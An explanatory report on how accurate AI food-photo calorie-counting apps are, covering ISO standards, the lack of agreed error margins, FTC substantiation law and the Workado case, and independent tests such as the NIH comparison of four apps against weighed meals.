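The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already has a standard for such apps, the technical specification *Health software* (2021), numbered ISO/TS 82304-2, which it confirmed in February 2026. When CEN-CENELEC (2021), the European standards bodies, introduced the specification, they gave calorie counting as their first example of what health apps do.

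Under the standard, an app's maker fills in a questionnaire with headings such as "Healthy and safe" and "Robust build", and gives the supporting evidence to an organisation that assesses apps. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers. The answers feed into a score and a coloured label inspired by the EU's energy label for appliances. The label is meant to help patients, doctors and insurers choose between apps.

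The ISO questions that come closest to accuracy are whether evidence supports the health benefit of using the app, whether that evidence includes peer-reviewed research on the app itself, and whether the maker follows a validation plan. None covers how far the app's measurements are from the truth or sets a limit on the error. A trial showing that users lost weight would support a claim of health benefit even if the calorie counts were badly wrong. The standard defines validation as confirming that a product meets the requirements for its intended use, so a maker that never wrote down an accuracy requirement could have little to confirm about accuracy.

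Serra and colleagues make a different and weaker complaint, that concerns persist about whether such standards suit diverse and vulnerable patients. The article they cite for this appeared in 2014, seven years before the standard. The benchmark they propose, with an allowable bias, limits of agreement and a minimum reliability, addresses the larger gap.

General ratings of app quality don't measure the accuracy of calorie counts either. In the Sydney study, the weight-loss app Noom scored 4.44 out of 5 on a scale for engagement, functionality, aesthetics and information quality, which may be a fair rating of how well the app is made.

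### How much error is acceptable?

The Zurich researchers call for performance targets but don't propose any. In 2023 they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a consensus on acceptable limits of agreement, and in 2026 they wrote that clinical nutrition has no agreed cut-off. Without an agreed margin, they couldn't run an equivalence test on their own data.

This leaves each team to judge its results by its own standard. The 2023 paper compares earlier studies that tested image-based tools against doubly labelled water. Most and colleagues found a shortfall of 600 kcal a day and concluded that their tool was not accurate. Boushey and colleagues found a shortfall of 563 kcal a day but placed their tool in a "superior position" to other methods, because its estimates rose and fell with the reference. Gemming and colleagues found a shortfall of 180 kcal and concluded that their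 tool had good validity, even though the difference was statistically significant.

Significance tests don't settle whether an app is accurate. In the 2023 study, SNAQ's shortfall of 330 kcal a day had a p-value of 0.07. The p-value was 0.022, which counts as significant, before the researchers tripled it because they were making three comparisons. That correction is good practice for avoiding false discoveries, but here the discovery would have been an error in the app, so the stricter test made the app look better.

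When planning its sample, the Zurich group treated a difference of 350 kcal a day as relevant, about 16% of what the women burned. That figure is the closest thing to a margin in the group's work. The shortfall was just under it, but the confidence interval ran from 106 to 553 kcal, so the true bias could be larger or smaller than 350 kcal.

*An automated image-based dietary assessment application*, a pilot study from New Zealand, shows how easily a tool can pass validation when no acceptable margin of error is set. It describes the app as comparable to the 24-hour recall, "a validated and widely used tool". But the app's estimates were about 430 kcal a day below the participants' estimated energy expenditure, and the recall's were about 410 kcal below, so agreement with the recall is weak evidence that the app is accurate.

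Some nearby fields do have numerical limits on error. Under US labelling rules, a packaged food is mislabelled if it contains over 20% more calories than the label states. The test is done on a mixture of 12 packages, so a single package can be further off, and the rule is much more lenient about food with fewer calories than stated. By the same 20% limit, SNAQ would have passed on average for the women of normal weight, who burned 17% more calories than it recorded, and failed for the women with obesity, who burned 37% more.

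Standards for wearable devices are stricter. The Consumer Technology Association, the US electronics industry's trade body, accepts a mean absolute percentage error of up to 10% for step counters and heart-rate monitors. INTERLIVE, a network of European universities working with the phone maker Huawei, has published protocols for testing such devices against steps counted from video and heart rate measured by electrocardiogram. Those references are cheap and close to perfect, so a standard is much easier to write for wearables than for food.

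Neither figure transfers directly. A 10% limit for each meal would currently rule out estimating from a photo alone, since even trained nutritionists were off by about 40% when judging weights by eye. A 20% limit on daily totals is achievable but too loose for many dieters. Someone who burns 2,500 kcal a day and logs 2,000 could be eating 2,400 within that limit, leaving a deficit of 100 kcal instead of 500.

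The acceptable margin of error has to depend on the use. A researcher comparing two groups can tolerate large individual errors if the bias is the same in both groups, but a dietitian advising one patient can't. A company that advertises 90% accuracy has in effect chosen its own margin of 10%.

A tighter margin also needs a larger study. Suppose an app has no bias at all and its errors vary from person to person as much as SNAQ's did in the 2023 study, with a standard deviation $s$ of about 600 kcal a day. For an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with margin $\delta$, the number of participants is roughly

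$$n \approx 8.6\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a margin of 20% of the women's energy expenditure, about 15 people would be enough. A margin of 10% needs about 60, and 5% needs about 250. Testing an app with some bias takes more people, and an app whose bias exceeds the margin should fail however many take part. Individual errors are even harder to measure precisely, and estimating each limit of agreement to within 100 kcal would take about 400 people.

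### The objection that such studies are slow and expensive

Developers can fairly reply that this is too much to ask of a small company that updates its app every few weeks. Serra and colleagues themselves say the high cost of doubly labelled water keeps many researchers from using it. In the 2023 study, a woman with roughly 30 kg of body water drank about 54 g of water enriched to 10% oxygen-18, around 50 times the natural level. The researchers then sent five urine samples per person from Zurich to a specialist laboratory in Groningen.

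Time is probably the bigger problem. Recruiting and testing the 30 women took from April 2020 to August 2022. For the study of women with obesity, the group invited 71 people, and 20 completed it. The last of them took part by January 2023, but the paper appeared in March 2026, so its results describe software that was at least three years old by then.

Cheaper reference methods can answer part of the question. In *Agreement Between an Artificial Intelligence-Based Meal Image Recognition System* (Sunto, Aizawa and colleagues, 2026), 36 university students in Japan recorded their food for the same ten days with an app and by weighing it. But someone who has just weighed their rice knows more than an ordinary user and may photograph it or correct the entry more carefully. The New Zealand pilot estimated energy expenditure from calorimetry, which measures the gases people breathe, and from wrist-worn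 motion sensors. This avoids the isotopes but adds the sensors' errors.

The least expensive option is to photograph weighed meals, as the NIH team did. Weighing the meals is laborious but only has to be done once, and anyone with the photos can then test each new version of an app in an afternoon. Frequent updates therefore don't justify having no accuracy figure. Studies with doubly labelled water could be done less often, for instance when a company wants to sell to clinics or to a new group of patients. Who should pay for either test is a separate dispute.

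Whoever runs the tests has to keep some of the photos in such a collection private, so that developers can't train their models on them.

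## The consumer-protection view: the evidence must match the claim

Nutrition researchers want apps tested before anyone calls them accurate, but they haven't agreed on how accurate an app should be. Consumer-protection authorities can often manage without that agreement, because they compare the evidence with what the company told its customers. A company that advertises 90% accuracy needs evidence of 90% accuracy, while one that advertises a quick, rough estimate needs little evidence.

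In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

### Proof before the advertisement runs

The rule goes back to a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a Pfizer sunburn treatment whose advertisements claimed it anaesthetised nerves. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but lawyers still cite the decision for the principle that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for any factual claim. MLM Law Library, a legal reference site, calls this the doctrine of substantiation.

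The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that anyone who advertises a fact also implies that they have grounds for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A company without evidence has therefore deceived its customers even if the claim turns out to be true. If a developer guessed that its app was 90% accurate and a later test confirmed the figure, the developer would still have broken the law when it made the claim.

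In practice the FTC would probably not bring a case against that developer. It may consider later evidence when deciding whether to act, and it considers a complaint often inappropriate if that evidence proves the claim. But it won't wait while a company runs tests it should have run earlier. The FTC can also charge that a claim is false rather than unsupported. The date of the evidence then doesn't matter, so an outside test done years after the advertisement first ran can still count against the company.

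An advertiser that cites evidence, with words like "studies show", must have at least the evidence it cites. For example, the FTC says a claim that two out of three doctors recommend a pain reliever must rest on a reliable survey. If an advertisement cites no evidence, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence the advertiser needs: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

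These factors can conflict. Serious consequences from a false claim raise the requirement, while a high research cost can lower it, because the FTC doesn't want the expense to keep useful information from the public. The FTC attached the 1984 statement to its decision against Thompson Medical, which sold a pain-relief cream called Aspercreme that contained no aspirin. The FTC required two well-controlled clinical trials before the company could claim that the cream worked, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

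### The higher standard for health claims

Claims about health benefits and safety usually need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which is staff advice for businesses and not binding law, defines this as research that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate and reliable. The research must also be sufficient in light of all the other relevant evidence, so a company can't cite one favourable study and ignore the rest.

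The guidance covers health-related apps, but it is mostly about claims of benefits, for which the FTC generally expects randomised controlled trials in people. A food-photo app that promises weight loss would need such a trial. For a claim about its calorie counts, the natural evidence is a comparison with a reference method. The guidance doesn't discuss measuring tools in any detail, but FTC staff say they give great weight to the accepted norms of the relevant field. For a calorie figure they would presumably consult nutrition researchers, who would ask for a validation study like the ones described above. Satisfied customers wouldn't be enough, because FTC staff write that surveys of consumers' experiences can never substantiate a claim about the effects of a health product.

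Much of the argument for this approach is that it interferes little. Developers don't need the FTC's permission to sell a food-photo app. A developer who believes, as SnapCalorie's Wade Norris does, that photos and people's own guesses are both quite inaccurate can say so and keep selling the app. A company needs more evidence only if it claims more, and it can reduce that burden at any time by weakening the claims on its website.

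The rule also puts the burden of proof on the company that chose the number and earns money from it. Users would need a kitchen scale and a lot of time to check the claim themselves. Because experts in each field judge the evidence, the same rule can cover a sunburn cream and a vision-language model without Congress writing a standard for either. Developers can still argue under this rule that a rough estimate is better than no record, since that argument doesn't require them to claim 90% accuracy.

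### Workado's 98 percent

The FTC's most relevant case about an AI accuracy figure concerned software that detects AI-written text. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, claimed that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard had written a text. It also claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023 to August 2024, the company sold unlimited use of the detector for $49 a month.

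According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model Workado used. They made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their test on academic text. They also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado's customers were mainly submitting marketing copy and other plain prose, yet the company advertised the academic figure and ran no test of its own.

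The 74.5% accuracy is the share of all texts that the model classified correctly, while the 53.2% covers only the texts that an AI wrote. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human ones ($2 \times 74.5 - 53.2 = 95.8$), so nearly all its mistakes were AI texts that it took for human.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the detector's accuracy rate as 53%, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair if the user wants to know whether the detector will flag an AI-written text. But on a mixed set of human and AI-written texts, the model was right about three quarters of the time, compared with half for a coin toss, so 53% was a loose figure for its accuracy.

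Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in August 2025. It applies to any Workado product that claims to detect AI-generated content, and has eight provisions:

1. Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless they are not misleading and it holds competent and reliable evidence for them. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when the company first makes the claim and each time it repeats it.
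2. The company must keep the data and documents behind that evidence. These include the test protocol, the reasons for choosing the metrics, the test data and their sources, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses.
3. It must email its subscribers a notice, worded by the FTC, about the 98% claim and the FTC's charge that it had no proof.
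4. It must give the order to its managers and relevant staff and collect signed receipts.
5. It must report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years, under penalty of perjury. It must also report changes such as a merger or a sale within 14 days.
6. For ten years it must create records of its revenue, staff and advertisements, and it must generally keep each record for five. It must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on its claims.
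7. It must produce records within ten days of a request and allow interviews with willing staff. FTC employees may pose as customers.
8. The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government goes to court over a violation.

Each violation can cost up to $53,088, but Workado paid nothing for the original claim, as lawyers at Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025). They also wrote that the standards for evidence behind AI performance claims are still developing. The first two provisions suggest where those standards are heading. A company has to explain why its test resembles real use, and it can't rely on an old result forever. Both requirements would be difficult to meet for a food-photo app that changes its underlying model every few months.

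The order doesn't make Workado publish any of this, although the FTC's official summary, *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), suggests it does. The summary describes nine provisions, but the order has eight. The extra one would have made Workado post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. That duty is missing from both the final order and the version of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) proposed that April. Both versions still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", which doesn't exist. Somebody probably cut the duty during drafting and overlooked the reference.

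Two advocacy groups asked for stronger terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wanted Workado to submit to independent testing, because ordinary customers have no way to check such claims. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for the same, and for the company to disclose on its website how well its detectors work. The FTC declined, replying that a company's evidence can include independent testing but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint. Workado must therefore be able to prove its next accuracy figure to the FTC, but its customers will still have to trust the company.

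### Earlier cases about health apps

The FTC applied this rule to phone apps long before generative AI. In 2011 it acted against the sellers of two apps advertised as treating acne with coloured light from the screen. The staff guidance still uses the example of a similar app, whose claim appears beside a disclaimer that the app is "for entertainment purposes only". FTC staff consider such a disclaimer useless because it contradicts the claim.

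The melanoma cases of 2015 are closer to food-photo apps, since the software used a phone picture to judge something the user couldn't check. The sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective claimed that their apps could assess the risk that a mole was melanoma. The FTC's settlement with MelApp's seller barred it from claiming that an app could detect melanoma unless that app had undergone human clinical testing. One commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, dissented because she thought her colleagues had read too much into the advertisements and therefore demanded too much evidence. A food-photo developer could similarly object that users take "accurate" to mean only better than guessing, though that would be harder to argue about a number like 90%.

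Aura Labs sold an app called Instant Blood Pressure from June 2014 to July 2015 and claimed that it was as accurate as a traditional cuff. Users put a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone to their chest. Researchers at Johns Hopkins found that the app missed about three quarters of people with high blood pressure. The FTC settled with the company in December 2016 for almost $600,000 but suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it. Apps like these may also count as medical devices, which are subject to separate rules.

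### AI cases since 2024

In September 2024 the FTC launched Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that used AI, or claims about AI, to deceive people. It brought 13 cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). But Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, while Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* counts more than a dozen brought or resolved since the operation began. By any of these counts, the FTC has challenged only a tiny share of the AI products on sale.

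Few of the cases concern measured accuracy. Loeb & Loeb's list includes a "robot lawyer", a tool for making websites accessible to disabled people, and business schemes that promised AI-driven earnings. The Workado and IntelliVision cases are closer to the calorie apps. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had among the highest accuracy rates on the market. Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to other businesses, so individual consumers haven't been the main focus lately.

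Getting money back is also slow. DLA Piper explains that if a company has violated only the FTC Act and won't settle, the FTC must win a final order in its own administrative process and then sue in federal court.

In December 2025 the FTC took the rare step of cancelling one of its own AI orders. The 2024 order had banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that could produce customer reviews in bulk. The Trump administration had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", as lawyers at Skadden explained in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The FTC reasoned that a tool isn't illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud.

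The Rytr case was about what customers could do with the product. The FTC had not accused the company of exaggerating how well it worked, so the reversal does little to help a company with an unsupported accuracy figure. In the same order, the FTC wrote that it would keep pursuing those who deceive consumers about what their AI can do. A month after the Action Plan came out, it had also approved the final Workado order by a 3-0 vote.

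In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC is concerned that companies may steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims, sometimes to comply with state laws, when users expect objective answers. The proposal has little to do with advertised accuracy. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, explains that the FTC generally doesn't have the same concern about mistakes caused by the limits of the technology. Missing the oil in a stir-fry would be such a mistake. The proposal might apply to a developer who deliberately lowered calorie estimates to please dieters, since it also covers undisclosed aims that aren't ideological.

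Industry and civil-liberties groups objected to the proposal. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, said the proposal treats efforts to reduce bias as potentially deceptive. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. Comments closed on July 31, and the proposal was still pending in early August. Even a final version would have limited force, since a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, according to BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026).

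### Self-regulation and the rules in Europe

The US advertising industry also reviews its own claims, through the National Advertising Division (NAD). Its decisions have no legal force, and the FTC said in 1984 that it wouldn't automatically follow a self-regulator's finding, whether or not it favored the advertiser. According to Fleischaker, one fault the NAD keeps finding in AI advertising is productivity claims that rest on users' impressions instead of measurements.

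NAD decisions can still become expensive for advertisers. In April 2025 the NAD recommended that Apple change or drop its "Available Now" claims for AI features it hadn't released yet. Lawyers for iPhone buyers quoted the findings in a class action, and in May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle it, without admitting wrongdoing. According to Loeb & Loeb, the buyers' lawyers used a consumer survey to estimate that the marketing of the improved Siri assistant raised the phone's price by 5.5%. A similar survey could estimate how much of a calorie app's subscription price people pay because they believe the app is 90% accurate.

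The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading claims about a product, including about the results of tests on it. Article 12 requires member states to let their courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. Under US law, making a claim without prior evidence is itself the violation, but a company that advertised an untested accuracy figure would face legal trouble under either system.

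Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. The UK advertising industry's own code, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies, is closer to the FTC's rule because it requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The ASA can investigate after a single complaint, so a sceptical customer could probably challenge the 90% claim more easily there than through the FTC.

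### Has anyone acted on a food-photo app?

There doesn't seem to be any public enforcement action or court case in the United States or Europe over a food-photo app's accuracy figure. An investigation could be under way, since the FTC rarely makes them public before they are finished. So far, Cal AI's founders have advertised their figure without any visible consequence.

The closest lawsuit concerned calories burned rather than eaten. In 2013 a California customer sued Nike and Apple, alleging that they had misrepresented how accurately the Nike+ FuelBand wristband tracked the calories people burned. The main grievance was that the wristband couldn't track every calorie, according to Crowell & Moring. Nike later settled and offered buyers $15 or a $25 gift card.

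Calorie figures on food packaging get more legal attention than those in apps. In January 2026 three customers sued the maker of David protein bars, alleging that tests had found up to 83% more calories than the label stated, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit alleges David Protein understates calories and fat content of its bars*. The choice of reference method matters here too, because the bars contain a modified fat that the body mostly doesn't absorb. But a customer who doubts a label can send the bar to a laboratory and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas someone who doubts an app's estimate has already eaten the meal, and no law limits the app's error.

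These gaps considerably weaken the consumer-protection view, which works well as a rule about what companies may say but much less well as a way to check whether their claims are true. The FTC usually steps in after customers have paid. Workado had stopped making its 98% claim about ten months before the FTC announced the case, and the blood-pressure app had been off sale for over a year when its maker settled. A small company might reasonably decide that an FTC case is too unlikely to justify a validation study.

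The rule also doesn't require companies to give an accuracy figure. MyFitnessPal, for example, promises speed, a claim that is easy to support but doesn't cover accuracy. If the FTC pursued food-photo apps more actively, some companies would run proper tests, but others would just remove their accuracy figures, leaving users no better informed.

### Applying the rule to "90% accurate"

If the FTC looked into Cal AI's claim, it wouldn't matter much that the figure appears more often in interviews than in the App Store, because FTC staff count press interviews and media appearances as advertising.

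The staff would then work out what the claim means to a reasonable customer. The number is ambiguous, and under FTC law an advertiser must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of its claim. Many people who download a calorie counter will take it to mean that the calorie counts are about 90% right.

On its blog, Cal AI limits the claim to visible foods. FTC staff expect such a qualification to be hard to miss, and they don't accept one that customers have to follow a link to find. The blog's qualification wouldn't help someone who heard the figure without it in an interview. The App Store listing's request to treat recommendations as suggestions is no better, because it doesn't mention how large the errors are.

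Several factors support requiring a proper test of the app's current version on the kinds of meals that customers photograph. Users can't easily check a calorie count, and a wrong one can undo a diet, or do more harm if somebody relies on the app for medical reasons. Testing on photos of weighed meals is also fairly cheap. A published benchmark for the AI model inside the app wouldn't be enough, as the Workado case showed.

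The NIH test of Cal AI and three other apps, which missed about a third of the calories and fat according to HealthDay's *How Accurate Are Photo-Based Calorie Apps?* (2026), bears on whether the claim is false. Suppose Cal AI did about as badly as the four apps did overall. If "90% accurate" means an average error of 10%, the claim fails, because the mean absolute error can never be smaller than the bias. If it means that 90% of scans come within 10% of the truth, the claim fails too, at least for meals of similar size. Even if every accurate scan were a full 10% too low and the app recorded nothing at all for the rest, the total shortfall would be

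$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 19\%$$

which is well short of a third. The claim could still be true if it refers only to naming foods, or if the meals in the test were unusually difficult.

Cal AI may also have run tests that it hasn't published. The FTC could demand to see them, and if they were sound and matched the claim, the company would have met its obligation to have evidence for it. The public would learn about the tests only if the company chose to publish them.

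SnapCalorie's claims are easier to assess because the company says what its evidence is. An advertiser that cites a study must have at least the support it claims to have. The staff guidance includes several cases where a real study doesn't fit the product, including one where the research tested a different formulation from the one on sale. SnapCalorie's study likewise tested an algorithm that the company has since replaced. The company's claim to be the most accurate calorie tracker also needs a comparison with current rivals, which a 2021 study can't provide.

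A company that has tested its app could avoid most of these problems by advertising the test results. It could write, for example, that in a test on 300 weighed home-cooked meals in March, half of its calorie estimates were within 20% of the true value. This claim would probably sell fewer subscriptions than "90% accurate".

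## Do advertised figures hold up against weighed meals?

Outside researchers have compared several food-photo apps' estimates with weighed food, and most of the errors they found were much larger than 10%. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) test covers products sold in 2026. The other studies used apps from 2024 or earlier, so their error figures describe older versions, but they give more detail on where the errors come from and whether users can fix them.

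### The NIH test of four apps

The NIH researchers took standardised photos of 102 meals from a diet study at the NIH Clinical Center, which compares a ketogenic diet, very low in carbohydrate and high in fat, with a standard one. They ran the photos through MyFitnessPal, Lose It!, Cal AI and Appediet and compared the estimates with values calculated from the metabolic kitchen's weights and food composition tables. Olivia Charles, a research fellow at the NIH, presented the results in July 2026 at the American Society for Nutrition's annual meeting, according to Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026).

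All four apps underestimated the calories. The meals averaged 918 kcal and ranged from 592 to 1,211. On average, the best app was about 250 kcal too low per meal (27% of the average meal) and the worst was nearly 345 kcal too low (38%). epocrates reports both calorie shortfalls but doesn't name the two apps.

Most of the missing energy came from fat. The apps' fat estimates were about 30 g too low per meal, roughly two tablespoons of oil. At 9 kcal per gram, that is 270 kcal, enough to account for the whole error of the best app and more than three quarters of the error of the worst. The apps must have missed more than the roughly one third of the fat that HealthDay (2026) reported, because if 30 g were a third, the average meal would have contained 90 g of fat, which is 810 of its 918 kcal. If fat supplied half the energy, the average meal had about 51 g and the apps missed almost 60% of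 it.

The apps did best on carbohydrate, perhaps because rice, bread and potatoes are easier to see than oil. Two of the apps had no statistically significant error in carbohydrate. Errors in energy, fat and protein varied a lot from meal to meal, so a company couldn't fix its app just by adding 300 kcal to every estimate.

MyFitnessPal and Lose It! were more accurate on higher-calorie meals than on lower-calorie ones. Underestimating every meal by about the same number of calories would produce this pattern if the researchers measured accuracy in percentages, since a missing 300 kcal is 51% of the smallest meal and 25% of the largest.

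The researchers tested more than 200 other meals and found that the apps did worse on the ketogenic ones, which they attributed to the high fat content. People on ketogenic diets mostly watch their carbohydrate, which the apps estimate best, but those who also count calories to lose weight would get a total that is much too low.

### Cal AI's result and its 90% claim

The range for the four apps is enough to judge Cal AI's claim. The best app had a mean absolute error of 27%, so Cal AI's accuracy on these meals, calculated as 100% minus its mean absolute error, was at most 73%.

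If the claim means that 90% of scans come within 10% of the truth, it fails even without the earlier assumption that the meals were of similar size. Suppose the inaccurate tenth of the scans were all of the largest meals, at 1,211 kcal, and the app recorded nothing for them. Suppose also that every other scan was a full 10% too low. The average shortfall per meal would be

$$0.1 \times 1211 + 0.1 \times (918 - 0.1 \times 1211) \approx 201 \text{ kcal}$$

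which is still less than the 250 kcal that the best app missed.

Cal AI's 90% figure could be true if it covers only visible foods, as the company's blog says, and if all the missing fat was hidden inside the food. But the figure would then leave out more than a quarter of the energy in these meals, which few customers would guess from "90% accurate".

Developers who want published support for a figure like 90% can find it in research on prototypes. Shonkoff and colleagues reviewed 52 studies, found average calorie errors from 0.10% to 38.3%, and concluded that AI methods match human estimates and could surpass them. The four apps' average shortfalls are in the upper part of that range, and their mean absolute errors must be at least as large.

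The prototypes had several advantages. When a paper gave several results, Shonkoff and colleagues used the one for the best-performing or main version of the system. That is reasonable for judging what the technology can do, but it overstates its accuracy in ordinary use. Errors were also lower on photos of single or simple foods. An average error of 0.1% is smaller than the uncertainty in the food tables, so it probably reflects an easy test. The reviewers couldn't combine the results into one average because very few systems ran on the same photos. Their search ended in May 2023, before most of today's vision-language models came out.

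### How far the NIH result can be trusted

The biggest reason for caution is that all the meals came from one feeding study. Research kitchens have to hit exact targets for fat and energy, and adding oil, butter or cream is an easy way to do that. If the NIH kitchen did so, its meals contained more hidden fat than most home cooking, and the apps would do better on an ordinary dinner at home. They might do no better on restaurant food, which often contains a lot of added fat too.

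The researchers also didn't correct the estimates as a user might. Aaron Hengist, a member of the team, limited his warning to people who use a photo app "without adjusting the portions or entering the amounts of food". The findings come from a conference abstract, and the American Society for Nutrition considers such findings preliminary until a peer-reviewed journal publishes them.

Errors in the reference values are a smaller concern. Food tables can be inaccurate for a particular piece of meat, but they are unlikely to be wrong by a third across 102 meals. Four apps also underestimated by similar amounts, which supports the finding, although the apps are not fully independent because MyFitnessPal owns Cal AI and shares its food database with it. The shortfall could be larger or smaller for other meals, but an error below 10% on ordinary mixed meals would be surprising given these results.

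### Good at naming food, worse at counting calories

In 2024 the best apps could name most foods, but their calorie estimates were poor. Li, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested seven apps on 22 photos in *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging*, the full paper behind the University of Sydney study mentioned earlier. They took the photos from 30 cm away at a 45-degree angle, in good light, and calculated each dish's energy from its recipe or product information.

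MyFitnessPal identified 97% of the 39 foods and ingredients in the photos, Fastic 92%, HealthifyMe 90% and Foodvisor 87%. The scoring was generous, since an app that recognised a mixed dish by name got credit for all its main ingredients. Lose It! and FatSecret identified only 46%. Lose It! didn't yet estimate calories from photos without help, but it did by the time of the NIH test.

Four of the apps estimated calories automatically. The table shows how far off they were for the seven mixed dishes.

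| Dish | Energy from recipe (kcal) | MyFitnessPal | Foodvisor | HealthifyMe | Fastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs on toast with butter | 388 | −35% | −34% | +10% | −23% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 356 | −13% | −30% | +25% | +26% |
| Hamburger | 549 | −45% | +1% | −29% | −18% |
| Beef and vegetable stir-fry | 359 | −39% | −47% | +66% | −12% |
| Beef pho | 340 | +16% | +49% | +12% | +3% |
| Bibimbap | 263 | +270% | +8% | +125% | −5% |
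| Pearl milk tea | 620 | −55% | none | −76% | −49% |

Only five of the 27 estimates were within 10% of the calculated value, and 12 were within 25%. The 49% overestimate for pho that the University of Sydney publicised came from Foodvisor; the other three apps were within 16%. No app did well on every dish. Foodvisor was almost exactly right about the hamburger but underestimated the stir-fry by nearly half.

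MyFitnessPal correctly identified bibimbap, a Korean rice dish, but recorded 972 kcal instead of 263. The researchers' version was a small bowl of brown rice, vegetables and chilli paste, while 972 kcal would fit a large restaurant serving with meat and egg. This overestimate offset underestimates for other dishes, so MyFitnessPal's total for all seven dishes was only 5% too low. Without the bibimbap, it was 33% too low. That is close to the average shortfall in the NIH test two years later, but six dishes are too few for the similarity to mean much.

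The researchers used one photo of each dish and only free versions and trials of the apps, so the percentages are a rough guide even to how accurate the apps were in 2024. The models behind these apps have improved since.

In the same study, researchers trained in dietetics typed three days of meals into 16 apps, without photos, for each of three diets (Western, Asian and one that followed Australian guidelines). The average errors ranged from about 225 kcal a day, an underestimate for the Australian-guideline diet, to about 360 kcal a day. The apps in the NIH test were 250 to 345 kcal too low per meal. The comparison favours manual entry, because the researchers knew exactly what was in each portion and an ordinary user wouldn't. It still suggests that most of the NIH error came from reading the photo and not from the food databases.

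### Which errors recur

Fat went uncounted in both the NIH and the Sydney tests. For the eggs on toast, MyFitnessPal left out 139 kcal of butter. Its errors on the toast and the egg nearly cancelled, so the butter accounts for the whole shortfall of 136 kcal. For the stir-fry, it identified all four main ingredients (beef, bok choy, carrots and mushrooms) and underestimated their combined energy by only 6%. It underestimated the whole dish by 39% because it missed another 128 kcal from the rest of the recipe, presumably oil and sauce.

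But apps don't always underestimate fat. In Sunto and colleagues' study of dietetics students, which used data from 2023, the free Japanese app FoodLog Athl overestimated fat by about 10 g a day. The likely reason is that it takes its figures from a database of about 140,000 dishes and products. The figure for a whole dish includes the usual amount of oil, which may be too much or too little for the plate in the photo, whereas an app that adds up the visible foods tends to leave the oil out.

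Portion size is the other recurring error. FoodLog Athl recognises the dish in a photo and assigns it a standard weight rather than measuring the food. It put the students' intake at 1,856 kcal a day, 9% above the 1,702 kcal from weighing. Its estimates of protein and carbohydrate were each about 15% too high. All but one of the students were women, and Sunto and colleagues suggest that their portions were smaller than the standard ones. The app's estimates also varied about twice as much from student to student as the weighed records did.

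An average error of 9% is much better than the other results here, but it doesn't come from an independent test of photo estimates. Two of the researchers developed the app. Dietitians also corrected obvious mistakes in the app's records before anyone calculated the totals, and the students were weighing the same food as they photographed it.

Standard portions can cause much larger errors for people who eat unusually small amounts. In *Validity of an AI-Assisted Dietary Recording Application for Family-Based Nutritional Management*, a study of young patients with anorexia nervosa, the app overestimated two patients' intake by more than 1,000 kcal a day. One had eaten a small bowl of ramen that was logged as a full serving, adding 261 kcal, and a plain rolled omelette that the app recorded as an omelette with rice, adding 522 kcal. For the other patient, a restaurant-style portion of an egg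 and rice dish added 759 kcal. These errors are dangerous because the patients appeared to be eating enough when they weren't.

Mixed dishes are hard because the software has to estimate both the recipe and the portion, and two bowls with the same name can differ by several hundred kilocalories.

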